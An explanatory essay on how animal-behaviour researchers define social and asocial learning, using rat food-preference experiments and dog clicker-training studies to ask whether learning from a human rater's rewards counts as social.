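# Social and Asocial Learning, and Whether Reward from Human Raters Is Social

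## How researchers define social learning, and why reward from a person is hard to place

Researchers who study animal behaviour distinguish social learning, in which other individuals play a part, from asocial learning, in which they play none. For example, a young monkey that has never met a snake may watch an older monkey panic at one and fear snakes from then on. This is social learning. If a frog finds prey whenever it hops to a certain spot, and so hops there more often, its learning is asocial.

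Those two cases are easy to classify, but a dog trained with treats is harder. The dog sits, a person gives it a biscuit, and over the following days the dog sits more often. It seems to have learned from its own actions, because nobody showed it how to sit and it got a biscuit when it did. But it also seems to have learned from the person, who was watching and gave the biscuit because they approved. If the person had preferred lying down and rewarded that, the dog would have learned to lie down instead.

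The term *rater-administered reward* covers any reward whose size or timing depends on a person's judgement of what the learner did. Dog trainers and parents give it, and engineers use a version of it when they train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Whether learning from such reward is social depends on the definition of social learning, and published definitions differ, sometimes by a single word.

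### An action and its consequence

Psychologists have a settled vocabulary for what happened to the dog. In her review *Social Learning in Animals*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (1994) takes it from the learning theorist Robert Rescorla. In this account, learning is a change in an animal that a specific experience causes at one time and that shows in its behaviour later. Three kinds of experience can cause this change, and Heyes illustrates all three with a frog sitting among reeds.

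The frog may hear a single stimulus, such as a rustle, perhaps many times, and come to turn its head less at the sound (habituation) or more (sensitization). Or it may meet two stimuli that go together, such as a rustle and then a predator, and come to react to the rustle. This is Pavlovian conditioning. The third kind of experience links something the frog does to something that follows, as when it hops from one place to another and gets a prey item. The prey is a reinforcer, an event that follows an action and makes the action more likely to recur. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions is called operant conditioning, or instrumental learning. The frog will also learn to hop less if a predator turns up whenever it hops, or if hopping keeps food from arriving.

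The dog's case is clearly of the third kind, with sitting as the action and the biscuit as the reinforcer. Heyes points out that researchers who study asocial learning classify it by the observable conditions under which it occurs. Here those conditions are an action, a consequence and a dependable link between them, and either a person or a machine could supply the biscuit without changing them. Calling the dog's learning operant conditioning therefore doesn't settle whether it was social, unless one has already decided that operant conditioning is asocial by nature.

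### Influenced, biased, facilitated

The most widely used definition comes from the same review. Heyes calls learning social when it is "influenced by observation of, or interaction with, another animal", typically one of the same species. Observing or interacting with the other animal's products, such as scent marks, also counts. She credits the idea to earlier work by Hilary Box and Bennett Galef. Asocial learning is learning without social interaction. She prefers that name to the older "individual learning" because social learning is also done by individuals.

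Heyes's general definition of social learning covers the dog because it includes "interaction". The dog need not have watched anyone do anything, but a person fed it at certain moments, and this changed what it learned. The dog does not fit, however, into any of the kinds of social learning that Heyes goes on to describe. She gives each of the three kinds of experience a social counterpart, and all three counterparts begin with observation. In stimulus enhancement, watching another animal exposes the learner to a single stimulus, such as an object the other animal is handling. In observational conditioning, the learner sees two events together, such as a snake and a frightened monkey. In observational learning, it sees another animal act and sees the result. Heyes separates observational learning from ordinary operant conditioning because the demonstrator, not the learner, makes the response.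 The dog made the response itself when it sat, so its learning does not belong in her social categories.

The review includes one case in which a person gives the rewards, under the older heading of copying. The usual examples are birds that reproduce song or human speech. On one account, which Heyes traces to Miller and Dollard in 1941, the learner produces parts of the model behaviour by chance and a human observer rewards the parts that match. Only the observer then needs to be able to tell how good the match is. This is very close to the kitchen example, but copying involves a model that the learner has heard or seen, whereas the dog has only a person giving rewards.

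Galef (2006), in *Social Learning in Animals*, an encyclopedia chapter that shares its title with Heyes's review, uses a different verb, defining social learning as a general term for processes that "allow social interactions to bias what individuals learn". "Bias" fits the dog rather well, since the person only determines which of the dog's many actions will be rewarded. The chapter gives two very different examples: local enhancement, in which an animal's normal activity draws others' attention to a part of the environment, and teaching, in which a model changes its own behaviour to help naive individuals learn.

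Galef also had a much narrower concept, social transmission. His early paper *The social transmission of acquired behavior* set three conditions for it: the behaviour of the two parties becomes more alike, the change outlasts their time together, and the interaction is sufficient to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it. The dog fails the first condition because it sits more often and the person does not.

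The biologists William Hoppitt and Kevin Laland objected to the word "influenced" in Heyes's 1994 definition. In the *Introduction* to their handbook *Social Learning* (2013), they point out that a companion whose presence gets in the way of learning also influences it. They replaced the word with "facilitated" and left the harmful cases to another term, social inhibition. The new wording has spread, and Kendal's *Social Learning and Teaching Overview* prints Heyes's definition with "facilitated" in place of the original word.

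The changed definition still covers a dog that a person scolds for jumping up, because the dog learns something (not to jump) and the scolding helped it learn that. Hoppitt and Laland themselves want to include an observer that learns what not to do by watching another make a mistake. It is harder to decide whether a person who rewards a dog has facilitated its learning. "Facilitated" means faster or better than some alternative, so the answer depends largely on which alternative is chosen. A dog that a person rewards for sitting learns quickly compared with a dog that nobody trains, but it may learn no faster than a dog whose biscuits drop from a machine that detects sitting. If so, it is hard to say that the *person* facilitated anything.

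For the spread of behaviour through a group, Hoppitt and Laland keep Galef's narrower term, social transmission, and define it more strictly. It occurs when one individual, A, has acquired a trait T, and A's performance of T, or some associated behaviour, has a lasting positive effect on the rate at which another individual, B, acquires or performs T. They use "rate" as in survival statistics. If the members of a large sample each acquire a trait at a rate of 0.5 per hour, the average wait is 1/0.5, or two hours. Transmission raises the rate and so shortens the wait. The definition requires A to have acquired the trait first, but training the dog in the kitchen doesn't, because a trainer who had never sat down could train it just as well.

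So the same two authors can say that the dog learned socially in their broad sense, even though nobody socially transmitted anything to it. They warn in a footnote that when they contrast "asocial" with social transmission, they do not mean that social cues had no effect. The gap between the two senses worries them because a researcher may show social learning in the broad sense and then claim culture for a species, when culture requires the narrow one. Likewise, showing that the dog learned socially, because a person affected what it learned, does not show that anything passed from the person to the dog.

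Some researchers have narrowed the term "social learning". Hoppitt and Laland cite Lonsdorf and Bonnie, who in 2010 reserved it for cases in which seeing a behaviour causes the observer to learn that same behaviour. Hoppitt and Laland keep the broad usage, partly because it is too well established to dislodge and partly because a narrow one would exclude cases that people in the field care about. They accept that the interesting question then becomes *how* a piece of learning is social, rather than whether it is.

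In *Imitation and local enhancement* (2013), Galef grants that a shared vocabulary has helped researchers communicate, but he argues that it has needlessly restricted what they study, not that the definition of social learning is too loose. He criticizes both Edward Thorndike's 1898 definition of imitation, learning to do an act from seeing it done, and the labels for simpler processes, such as local enhancement. He suggests that researchers have mistaken labelling these simpler processes for understanding them, when they know essentially nothing about what controls them or how they develop.

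*Laboratory studies of imitation/field studies of tradition* (Galef, 2015) describes how Thorndike tested whether an animal's idea of an act could produce the act. Imitation was one of his tests. In another, he moved an animal's limb by hand through an action that led to reward, to see whether the animal would then learn the action faster. He found no sign that it did. Later researchers forgot this second test, but generations of psychologists took up the imitation test and made the demonstrator the centre of the field. Their research was built on acts that animals witness, so they had little reason to ask what a person contributes by giving a dog biscuits without demonstrating anything.

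### Information that others give off without meaning to

Besides disagreeing about how another individual must affect the learner, researchers disagree about whether that individual's intentions matter. Kendal reports that researchers on nonhuman animals use social learning to mean just "the acquisition of information from others who inadvertently emit it". Her example is the wild British birds that learned to peck open milk bottles for the cream. Birds that had already fed unintentionally drew other birds' attention to the bottles by leaving open tops behind.

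Kendal reports this usage more than she insists on it. She allows that social learning, as an umbrella term, may include active teaching or explicit communication, and she arranges the processes along a continuum from inadvertent social learning to the active teaching of skills. Reader (2016) takes a similar position in *Animal social learning*. He says that his review concentrates on cues which animals produce inadvertently, and sets aside communication signals because they are by definition evolved specializations. But one of his first examples of social learning, a few paragraphs earlier, is meerkats teaching their pups to handle scorpions. He treats the inadvertent case as more general without limiting social learning to it.

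Heyes gives a strict definition of social learning in a footnote to *What's Social About Social Learning?* (2012). She repeats her earlier definition almost word for word but excludes teaching, signalling and communication, because in those cases the behaviour of the observed individual is "adapted or intended to communicate information to the observer". She adds that learning through language is neither social nor asocial. In 1994 the two classes had covered all learning, but the 2012 definition leaves much of what people learn from one another outside both.

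Other authors do not make this large exclusion. Galef's encyclopedia chapter names teaching as a process of social learning. Hoppitt and Laland count a recipe that one chef writes down for another as social transmission, even if the second chef never sees the first one cook. They note that in most animal cases the demonstrator does not try to pass on knowledge, but only to caution that the word "demonstrator" might suggest it does. Heyes makes the absence of such an attempt a condition of social learning. One argument for this is that if evolution or intention has shaped one party's behaviour to inform the other, the sender is part of the explanation for the learning, and biologists already have a separate definition of teaching for such cases. However, the condition means that "asocial" and "not social" are no longer equivalent.

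### Four criteria, and how the dog fares

These definitions use four different tests. The table summarizes what the authors wrote, but none of them published such a list, and some of them support more than one entry.

| Criterion | The test | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Learning is social if the learner observed another individual or interacted with it, and this affected the learning. | Heyes in 1994; Galef, with "bias"; Hoppitt and Laland, for helpful effects only |
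| Content | Learning is social if the learner acquires information that the other individual had. | Kendal; Heyes in 2012, in a weaker form; Hoppitt and Laland, for social transmission |
| Inadvertence | Learning is social only if the other individual gives the information off without being adapted, or intending, to convey it. | Heyes in 2012; Kendal, as a report of common usage |
| Mechanism | Learning is social only if it uses a learning process that asocial learning lacks. | An old assumption, which Heyes describes in order to reject it |

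By the influence criterion, the dog's learning is social, because its interaction with the person determined what it learned. If anything, the criterion is too broad. Heyes describes an experiment in which jays and nutcrackers had to take covers off food wells, some after watching another bird do it and some entirely through their own efforts. She calls the second condition asocial learning, as anyone in the field would, even though people had set up the wells, the covers and the food. She does accept that people can be social partners for birds, since she counts goslings as social learners when they watched a human hand open a box and then explored the place it had touched. In practice, then, a person counts as a social influence when showing an animal something, but as part of the apparatus when arranging for the animal's actions to be rewarded.

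That practice is sensible for food wells. An experimenter baits the well beforehand, and the bird then deals with a cover and some food. The person in the kitchen watches each attempt and decides whether to reward it. If she changes her mind about what a proper sit looks like, what the dog learns changes too. The term *rater-administered reward* refers to this continuing judgement, which is the best reason not to treat her as a piece of equipment.

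Learning by trial and error does not rule the dog out as a social learner either. Kendal contrasts social learning with trial and error, in which animals rely only on their own experience, "without recourse to social cues or guidance". But the birds at the milk bottles used trial and error too. Tops opened by other birds drew them to the bottles, and then, as Kendal describes such cases, they learned the behaviour for themselves, asocially. Galef says the same of local enhancement in general. The field counts these birds as social learners because others influenced one stage of the process. Others influenced a different stage of the dog's learning. Other birds led the newcomer to the bottle, where the cream rewarded it, whereas the dog sat unprompted and a person rewarded it. Counting only the first kind of influence as social needs an argument, and none of these authors gives one.

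The dog's learning is not social by the inadvertence criterion, because the person gives the biscuit on purpose, so that the dog will sit again. It would still fail the criterion if the biscuit were only a reward and not a message, so that Heyes's exclusion of communication did not apply. The person deliberately conveys any information the biscuit carries about what they want, and if it carries none, they have emitted no information. Failing this test does not make the learning asocial, at least for Heyes in 2012. If the person is communicating by giving the biscuit, the dog belongs with pupils and listeners in her third region.

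The mechanism criterion gives a quick answer, but not a very useful one. The dog doesn't count as a social learner because operant conditioning is the standard example of an asocial process. But Heyes argues that social and asocial learning share all their learning mechanisms. If she is right, the monkey that learned to fear snakes doesn't count either, and neither does any other learner. Kendal notes that there is evidence against this view. None of these researchers proposes the criterion as a definition, and Reader states explicitly that researchers define social learning by its outcome, not by the underlying process.

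The dog is hard to place on the content criterion. Kendal writes of animals exploiting the knowledge of more experienced companions. Heyes requires slightly less, that another individual "plays some role in supplying the learner with the information". The dog learned that sitting, in this kitchen with this person, brings a biscuit, which the person already knew. In ordinary cases, however, the knowledge is about something that would be true anyway. There is cream under the foil, for example, whether or not another bird has found it. The rule about sitting holds only because the person keeps to it, and it will end when the biscuits stop. It could be described as information that the person had and the dog now has too, or as a fact about the dog's surroundings that the person created and the dog discovered by itself. Both authors' wordings allow either description.

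## Rats that learn which food to eat from a companion

A rat that smells cinnamon on another rat's breath will later choose cinnamon-flavoured food. Galef and his students studied this effect for more than ten years, and it has become a standard example of social learning. It differs from the case of the dog and its biscuits because the other rat provides information but no reward.

Galef (1995), in *Norway Rats' Communication About Foods and Feeding Sites*, describes the procedure, which he designed to resemble a forager's return to its burrow. Two rats share a cage for two days. The experimenter then moves one of them, the demonstrator, behind a screen and withholds its food for 24 hours so that it will eat when given food. The demonstrator next spends half an hour in another room with powdered chow flavoured with either cinnamon or cocoa. It then returns to its cage mate, the observer,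 for 15 minutes. Finally, the experimenter removes the demonstrator and leaves the observer for 22 hours with two weighed bowls of chow, one of each flavour. Observers eat more of the flavour their demonstrator ate, although they never saw it eat.

Galef and Wigmore (1983) reported the effect in *Transfer of information concerning distant foods*. Galef, Kennett and Wigmore (1984), in *Transfer of information concerning distant foods in rats*, found that it was robust, appearing in the laboratory-born young of wild rats, in hungry and well-fed observers, in weanlings and adults, and between strangers as well as cage mates.

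### What the observer gets from the demonstrator

The observer might see, taste or smell what its demonstrator has eaten. Wigmore (1982) tested which sense matters in *Olfactory Communication in Rats*, a thesis that Galef supervised. With a wire screen between the two rats, 15 of 16 observers ate more of their demonstrator's flavour than of the other. With clear plastic instead of wire, observers could see their demonstrators but not smell them, and only about half ate more of the demonstrator's flavour, as expected by chance. Wigmore then anaesthetized 20 demonstrators after their meal and placed each one with its nose 1.5 centimetres from the screen, where the observer could sniff but not touch it. Eighteen of the 20 observers still preferred the demonstrator's food. Observers that had temporarily lost their sense of smell showed no preference, although a separate test confirmed that rats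 in this state could tell the two foods apart.

So smell is necessary, but rats hesitate to eat unfamiliar food, and a demonstrator might simply make a new smell familiar. Galef tested this by letting rats live with both flavours for a week. On five of those days, he also gave each rat half an hour alone with one of the two, and this had no effect on what it chose. When he replaced these half hours with meetings with demonstrators, the rats' choices changed dramatically, even though both flavours were already familiar.

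So something about the other rat besides the smell of the food must matter. Galef powdered the faces of anaesthetized rats with one of the flavours and presented them to observers, which then showed a strong preference for that flavour. The effect was weaker with dead rats whose faces were powdered and with live rats powdered at the rear and presented rear first. Rat-sized rolls of cotton had no effect. Dead rats don't breathe, and the rear of a live rat is away from its breath, so Galef looked for the additional cue in the breath.

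Rats breathe only through the nose, so Galef and his collaborators could find out what was in the breath by comparing air from the nose with air from the mouth. In *Carbon disulfide*, Galef, Mason and colleagues (1988) identified two sulfur compounds, carbonyl sulfide and carbon disulfide, and tried the second because it is a liquid and easier to handle. A few drops of carbon disulfide solution, at ten parts per million, made a food-dusted wad of cotton as effective as an anaesthetized rat at changing which food other rats later chose. Wads moistened with distilled water did not change later choices.

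The observer therefore needs two smells together, one that identifies the food and one that comes with a living rat. When Galef had human volunteers sniff the breath of recently fed rats, they named the right diet 85 to 90 per cent of the time but reported no craving for it. The second smell turns knowledge of what another rat ate into a preference for that food, and it seems to do this only for rodents.

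The observer learns what another rat ate, but not whether the food made that rat ill. Wigmore injected demonstrators with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, straight after their meal, and 10 of 12 observers still preferred the food that the sick rat had eaten. Galef reports that this happened in experiment after experiment. Observers can also learn from several companions in turn. *Utilization by Norway rats (R. norvegicus) of multiple messages concerning distant foods* describes experiments with 360 rats in which observers met a series of demonstrators that had each eaten a different diet. The observers kept the information about each diet separate for at least 12 hours and used it when they fed.

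By the content criterion this is clearly social learning, since the demonstrator has eaten the food and the observer has not. The inadvertence criterion is harder to apply, because Galef calls the effect communication and Heyes's strict definition excludes communication. Yet Heyes treats these rats as one of the most carefully analysed examples of social learning. This is consistent if evolution has shaped the observer's response to breath but not the breath itself. An unconscious rat does nothing to advertise its meal, and Wigmore concluded that demonstrators transmit the information inadvertently. But these experiments did not test whether rats' breath contains carbon disulfide because it informs other rats.

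### Why reward cannot explain the preference

The procedure doesn't reward the observer for preferring cinnamon. The preference appeared even when Wigmore's anaesthetized demonstrators were out of reach, so the observer doesn't need to lick crumbs off the demonstrator's fur to acquire it. In the test, both bowls hold the same chow with different flavouring, and nobody responds to the rat's choice.

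Company may be rewarding in itself, but this doesn't help explain the result either. An observer gets company whatever it does, and gets as much from a demonstrator that has eaten cocoa as from one that has eaten cinnamon. The two groups of observers differ only in what their demonstrators ate, so that must cause the difference in their later choices.

In *Olfactory bulb encoding during learning under anesthesia*, the researchers anaesthetized both the observer and demonstrator mice and held them nose to nose, without touching, for one minute. An unconscious mouse performs no action that could be rewarded, so learning under these conditions cannot be operant conditioning, which is almost certainly how the dog learns.

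### When the learner's own results take over

Many cases mix social and asocial learning. In 1972 the psychologists Thomas Zentall and J. M. Levine gave thirsty rats a lever that delivered water. Rats that had first watched another rat press the lever learned to press it in fewer trials than rats that had not. Heyes thinks that watching probably drew the observers to the lever, but that they would not have kept pressing it reliably if they had not received water.

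Galef has argued elsewhere that animals often pick up a behaviour from others and then keep or drop it depending on its consequences for them. This would explain how animals can risk learning from companions who may be wrong, since they will drop a useless habit.

Galef's own rats fit this view only partly. Observers that met demonstrators for half an hour on each of five days kept their preference for at least two weeks, with both flavours available throughout. This is expected if both foods are equally good, because the rats' own experience then gives them no reason to change. But Galef also fed rats a food they liked and made them ill with lithium chloride, so that they learned to avoid it. He then let some of them spend time with healthy demonstrators that had just eaten the same food. In the 22-hour test that followed, these rats ate it as if they had never been ill. At least over the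 length of the test, a companion's influence overrode what the rats had learned from their own eating, so the view describes a common pattern that has exceptions.

The lever-pressing rats are a problem for classifying learning by its process. After the first press, they learned by operant conditioning, as the dog did when it learned to sit, yet researchers still classify the case as social learning. A defender of the mechanism criterion could reply that the social part is whatever the rat learned earlier by watching. The criterion then depends on whether learning by watching involves a distinct process.

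### Whether social learning has a mechanism of its own

In a 1994 review, Heyes matched three kinds of social learning with three kinds of asocial learning, drawing on experiments for each. In the experiments on stimulus enhancement, a monkey watched its neighbour choose one object from a set, then tended to choose the same kind of object from its own identical set.

One of her examples of observational conditioning, the counterpart of Pavlovian conditioning, has unusually good controls. Pigeons each received a box of grain under a paper cover with a red spot on it. Some had already seen another pigeon pierce the red spot and eat the grain inside. They pierced their own covers faster than pigeons that had seen only the piercing, with an empty box, or only the eating, through a hole already made, so the effect depended on seeing the two events together.

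In a study of observational learning, the counterpart of operant conditioning, Heyes and two colleagues found that rats learned from another rat's failures. They first trained rats to push a joystick in one direction for food. Some of these rats then watched another rat push it and get nothing. When the experimenters stopped rewarding the trained rats too, those that had seen pushes fail in the direction they were trained to push pushed the least. Rats that had seen pushes fail in the other direction pushed more, and rats that had seen no pushing pushed the most.

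Heyes reasons that if social and asocial learning occur under the same conditions, they probably use the same mechanisms. In 1994 she offered the matches between them only as hypotheses. She was right to be cautious, because two different processes could respond to the same conditions. Her 2012 paper adds other kinds of evidence.

Some of the evidence concerns whether social and asocial learning vary together. Heyes cites a survey of 62 primate species in which the species with more reports of social learning also had more reports of asocial learning and innovation, even after the researchers controlled for brain volume, body mass and how much each species had been studied. The two abilities could share a mechanism, or two separate mechanisms could have evolved side by side. Differences between individuals of one species are more informative. Pigeons that quickly learned from another pigeon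 how to unstop a test tube were also quick to work out a seed box by themselves. Male zebra finches with more complex songs, which they learn from other males, needed fewer trials to learn to flip a lid off a food well. A shared mechanism would explain these results, but so would good health or good early nutrition, since either could help a bird with both tasks.

Solitary animals can also learn from others, which is evidence against a special evolved mechanism for social learning, because species that rarely meet others should lack one. Octopuses that have seen another octopus attack one of two coloured objects are more likely to attack that one. In another experiment, red-footed tortoises had to walk around a fence to reach food. None of the four that tried on their own managed it, but all four that first watched a trained tortoise did. Eight tortoises are very few, but the result is hard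 to attribute to luck. If four of the eight were going to succeed regardless, the chance that they would be exactly the four watchers is 1 in 70. The larger doubt is about how solitary these animals are. Heyes herself would like to know more about how often they meet in the wild, and about the earlier lives of the ones in the experiments.

There is a more direct test for Galef's rats. If an observer learns about cinnamon by Pavlovian conditioning, with breath in place of Pavlov's food, its learning should show the usual side effects, such as blocking. Blocking means that an animal that already knows one stimulus predicts an event learns less about a second stimulus that appears alongside it. A rat that has already met marjoram on a companion's breath should therefore learn less about cinnamon when it meets both. Galef and Paula Durlach looked for this in 1993 and did not find it, but they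 had given the rats only one earlier meeting with marjoram and suspected that this was too few. Heyes reports that a later study used their design with five earlier meetings and found blocking. I count any test like this as stronger evidence than the tortoises, because it probes the learning process itself.

On this account, social learning is still distinctive in what comes before the learning. Heyes separates the mechanisms that supply information, such as perception, attention and motivation, from those that store it, and compares the difference to that between chewing and digesting. The supplying mechanisms can be specialized for learning from others. Mice, for example, have a set of smell neurons that are highly sensitive to carbon disulfide, a chemical in rodent breath. *An olfactory subsystem that detects carbon disulfide and mediates food-related social learning* reports that mice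 need these neurons to acquire a food preference from a companion. Experience can also tune attention. Zenaida doves from a colony that feeds together peacefully learned where to find food more readily from other doves, while doves from a colony that fights over food learned more readily from grackles, another species they feed beside.

### Simulating social learning with ordinary learning rules

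Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, turned the idea of a shared mechanism into a computer model. Its learner meets a stimulus S, responds with a behaviour B, and then meets a second stimulus S′. It updates two numbers:

Δv(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v is the value of responding to S with B, w is the learned value of S, and u is the inborn value of what comes next. The speed of learning, α, is 0.1 in the simulations, so each update moves the old value a tenth of the way towards the value of what followed. The first equation covers operant conditioning and the second Pavlovian conditioning. Neither has a special term for other animals, which enter the model as stimuli like any others.

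The second equation can describe Galef's rats. Suppose the smell of breath has an inborn value of 10 and the smell of cinnamon starts at 0. One meeting raises the value of cinnamon to 1 and a second to 1.9, and the rat need not do anything. Only the inborn value of breath is specific to rats. Lind and colleagues suggest that a familiar individual makes the new smell attractive, but the effect also occurs between strangers, so familiarity can't be essential.

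The model includes a case similar to the lever-pressing rats, in which a young gull is inclined to approach other gulls. In the simulation, it meets an unknown food with an experienced gull 20 per cent of the time and alone otherwise. When it approaches the experienced gull, it reaches the food and is rewarded, so it learns to approach the food on its own sooner than a gull that never has company. The benefit is greater when the task has several steps. A learner with ten possible behaviours needs on average 1,000 attempts to find a rewarded sequence of three by chance, and a companion can let it start partway through. If approaching the food is no longer rewarded once the other gulls have gone, the value of approaching falls and the gull stops doing it, much as Galef's view predicts.

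Lind and colleagues checked the model against twelve terms from the literature on social learning and concluded that it accounts for ten, including stimulus enhancement and the rats' food preferences. It does not account for copying unfamiliar actions, or for learning the value of an action only by seeing another individual perform it, because its learner must perform a response to learn it. They write that good evidence of such learning would force them to revise the model. The joystick experiment seems to be such evidence, which would make their set of rules incomplete, though the rules could still be right about the processes they cover.

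### Objections, and what follows for the dog

Kendal, Boogert and colleagues argue in *Social Learning Strategies* that social learning relies partly, but not entirely, on associative learning. They cite research in which children, chimpanzees and gorillas learned better from living models than from inanimate ones. Greater attention to the living models did not fully explain the difference, and the learners also seemed to encode and remember those models' actions more deeply. If so, company affects how learners store information as well as what information they receive, whereas Heyes says it has no special effect on storage. Kendal and colleagues say only that this work "may provide evidence" of an evolved specialization, and better memory for some events could still be a stronger version of an ordinary process.

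Reader takes the middle position that general associative processes may underlie much social learning, but that researchers have to show this case by case. More recently, *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* extends the general account to people. It argues that one simple reward-learning mechanism can explain key parts of researchers' list of at least 26 social learning strategies, such as copying the majority or copying successful people.

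*Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (Alem, Perry and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the practical difficulty with bumblebees. The bees could reach a reward only by pulling a string, and very few worked this out unaided. Most learned when the experimenters trained them step by step, and untrained bees also learned after watching a trained bee from a distance. A bee that pulls a string may have learned from a human trainer or from another bee, and associative learning is involved either way.

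If Heyes is right, even the learning of the rat that smelled cinnamon on a companion's breath fails the mechanism criterion, and a definition that excludes the field's standard example is not very useful. Some cases might meet the criterion if Kendal and colleagues are right, but the blocking result suggests that the rat's learning would still fail it.

Operant conditioning therefore doesn't make the learning asocial for the thirsty rats or the dog, and sharing that mechanism with the rats isn't enough to make the dog's learning social. The classification has to depend on what the other individual contributed. Galef's demonstrators provided information about a food but no reward, whereas the person in the kitchen provided the reward, and any information the dog received had to come through that reward.

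## Dogs trained with a clicker and dogs trained by demonstration

The person in the kitchen rewards something the dog already does. Professional trainers also use rewards to teach a dog actions it has never performed, often with a clicker, a small metal noisemaker. Claudia Fugazza and Ádám Miklósi, who study animal behaviour in Budapest, have compared this method with one in which the dog copies a person. They classify copying as social learning and clicker training as individual learning, based on how they see the trainer's role.

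### How clicker training works

The trainer begins by clicking and then feeding the dog, many times over, until the click itself works as a reward. Then the trainer waits until the dog happens to do something a little like the target act, clicks at that instant, and gives the dog food, which makes the dog do it more often. The trainer then withholds the click until the dog does something slightly closer to the target, and keeps raising the requirement until the dog performs the whole act. Psychologists call this shaping.

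The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the procedure in a 1951 magazine article. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, says the article was the first to use the word in print. Skinner's example was teaching a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then picks a higher one. Joseph Roddy, a reporter for *LOOK* magazine, doubted that it was so easy. He brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to get her to "run up the wall". Skinner put stripes on a wall and rewarded jumps to higher and higher stripes, using the photographer's flash in place of a click and following it with meat. It took him twenty minutes. Peterson thinks he was lucky, because Dalmatians jump readily and the stripes, which Skinner had put up to guide his own eye, probably gave Agnes something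 to aim at.

The click itself matters less than many trainers believe. *The click is not the trick* (2021) reports three experiments in which a trainer shaped untrained shelter puppies with food alone, with a spoken sound followed by food, or with a click followed by food. In the experiment on sitting still, the puppies that got only food learned to sit for longer than those that also heard the spoken sound. The clicker group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. In the other two experiments, which taught puppies to touch objects with their noses, the three methods worked about equally well. Feng, Howell and Bennett (2017) also found that experimental results differ from people's own impressions of how clickers compare with other signals.

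### Copying a person on command

In the "Do as I do" method, the owner performs an act that the dog already knows, says "Do it!", and rewards the dog for doing the same. After practice with a few familiar acts, the dog can copy new ones. To teach a new act, the owner tells the dog to stay and watch, performs the act, and says "Do it!"

The dog therefore learns to copy by operant conditioning, in which a person rewards it when they judge that its act matches the demonstration. If learning from a handler's rewards is asocial, then the social method, "Do as I do", depends on a skill the dog learned asocially.

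In *Social learning in dog training* (2015), Fugazza and Miklósi compared the two methods with 38 dog-owner pairs. Twenty pairs used "Do as I do" and 18 used a clicker. Each pair had two sessions, in random order, to teach two acts new to all the dogs. One was to push open a cabinet's sliding door, which the experimenter had left five centimetres ajar. The other was to jump in the air, raising at least the front paws. A pair succeeded if the dog performed the act five times in a row within 30 minutes. Owners in the clicker group could not lure the dog or give it hints by voice or gesture, but both groups could use food.

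Pairs that succeeded in their second session then had ten minutes to attach a new word to the act. The next day, the owner stood still with closed eyes and said the word, first in a different place and then where the pair had trained.

| Test | "Do as I do" | Clicker | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding door, within 30 minutes | 19 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 0.038 |
| Jump, within 30 minutes | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 | 0.10 |
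| Recall after a day, different place | 11 of 14 | 1 of 11 | 0.001 |
| Recall after a day, same place | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 | 0.07 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant when its P value is below 0.05. By that standard the methods differed for the door but not for the jump. *The click is not the trick* says that the method did not influence whether dogs learned to jump. That is too strong, because the gap in success rates was slightly larger for the jump (70 per cent against 39) than for the door (95 against 67), and with so few dogs the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Among the pairs that succeeded, those using "Do as I do" were also significantly faster at both acts.

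The main weakness is that Fugazza and Miklósi did not assign pairs to methods at random. They recruited owners who had passed an exam in "Do as I do" with their dogs, and professional trainers who already used clickers. Everyone was therefore competent, but the dogs differed in what they had practised, and some had spent much more time watching their owners for instructions. The timing, however, favoured the clicker group, because the clock started at the first click and left out any wait for the dog's first rewardable movement. For the other group, it started at the first demonstration.

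The recall result is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret. Fugazza and Miklósi think that dogs form a mental representation of an act they have watched, which helps them recall it in a new place. They may be right, but the two groups also learned the word differently, which could have affected recall. Clicker trainers first said it while the dog was performing the act, whereas the other owners said it straight after a demonstration.

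It is also unclear what the dogs learned from the demonstrations. A dog that sees its owner open a door may copy the movement, or may learn only that the door should end up open. For the jump, Fugazza and Miklósi suggest more simply that seeing its owner jump primes a dog to do what it was already inclined to do. Two of the seven owners who tried to attach a word to a copied jump failed, perhaps because their dogs would jump only when the owner did. In *The 'Do as I Do' as a new method for studying imitation*, Fugazza and Miklósi (2017) recommend combining the method with a two-action test, in which different dogs see the same result achieved in different ways. If each dog then uses the way it saw, priming by the result alone cannot explain its choice. The 2015 comparison included no such test.

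### Whether a machine could do the trainer's job

Fugazza and Miklósi describe clicker training as "a method that relies on individual learning" because the dog discovers by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The trainer's main role is "delivering the secondary reinforcement with proper timing". This reinforcement is the click, which is followed by food.

The label also fits a definition that Miklósi had used before. Kubinyi, Pongrácz and Miklósi (2009), in *Dog as a model for studying conspecific and heterospecific social learning*, say that social learning has taken place when learning accounts for some of the similarity between two individuals' behaviour. A clicker trainer who sits on a chair while a dog opens a cabinet is not behaving like the dog, so there is no similarity to explain. But this definition is narrow, because it also leaves out an animal that watches another make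 a mistake and learns to do the opposite, which Hoppitt and Laland wanted to include.

The argument about the trainer's role is more interesting because it does not depend on similarity. If the trainer only delivers well-timed rewards, a machine that delivered them at the same moments should teach the dog the same thing.

Peterson reports that in all of Skinner's published work before 1943, a machine delivered the rewards. In a note introducing Peterson's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, the trainer Karen Pryor describes how Skinner then detached a feeder's switch and worked it himself to teach a pigeon to bowl. He operated the switch when the pigeon looked at the ball, then when it touched the ball, and so on, until it was knocking a small wooden ball down an alley at toy pins. Skinner took over from the machine because someone had to decide which movements were getting closer to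 bowling.

Machines can now make some of these decisions. NC State's *New Tech Uses Hardware, Software to Train Dogs More Efficiently* (2016) describes a system in which a dog wears a harness with motion sensors, and a computer beeps and releases a treat when the dog goes from standing to sitting. The engineers had to balance speed against accuracy, because waiting for near certainty meant rewarding the dog too late, while responding at once often meant rewarding the wrong posture. They tuned the system with 16 dogs and compared it with an expert trainer. The computer rewarded the right posture 96 per cent of the time and the trainer 100 per cent. Their average reaction times were about the same, but the computer's varied much less. These figures don't measure how quickly dogs learned from the computer, but it would be surprising if a dog failed to learn to sit from rewards so similar to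 a trainer's.

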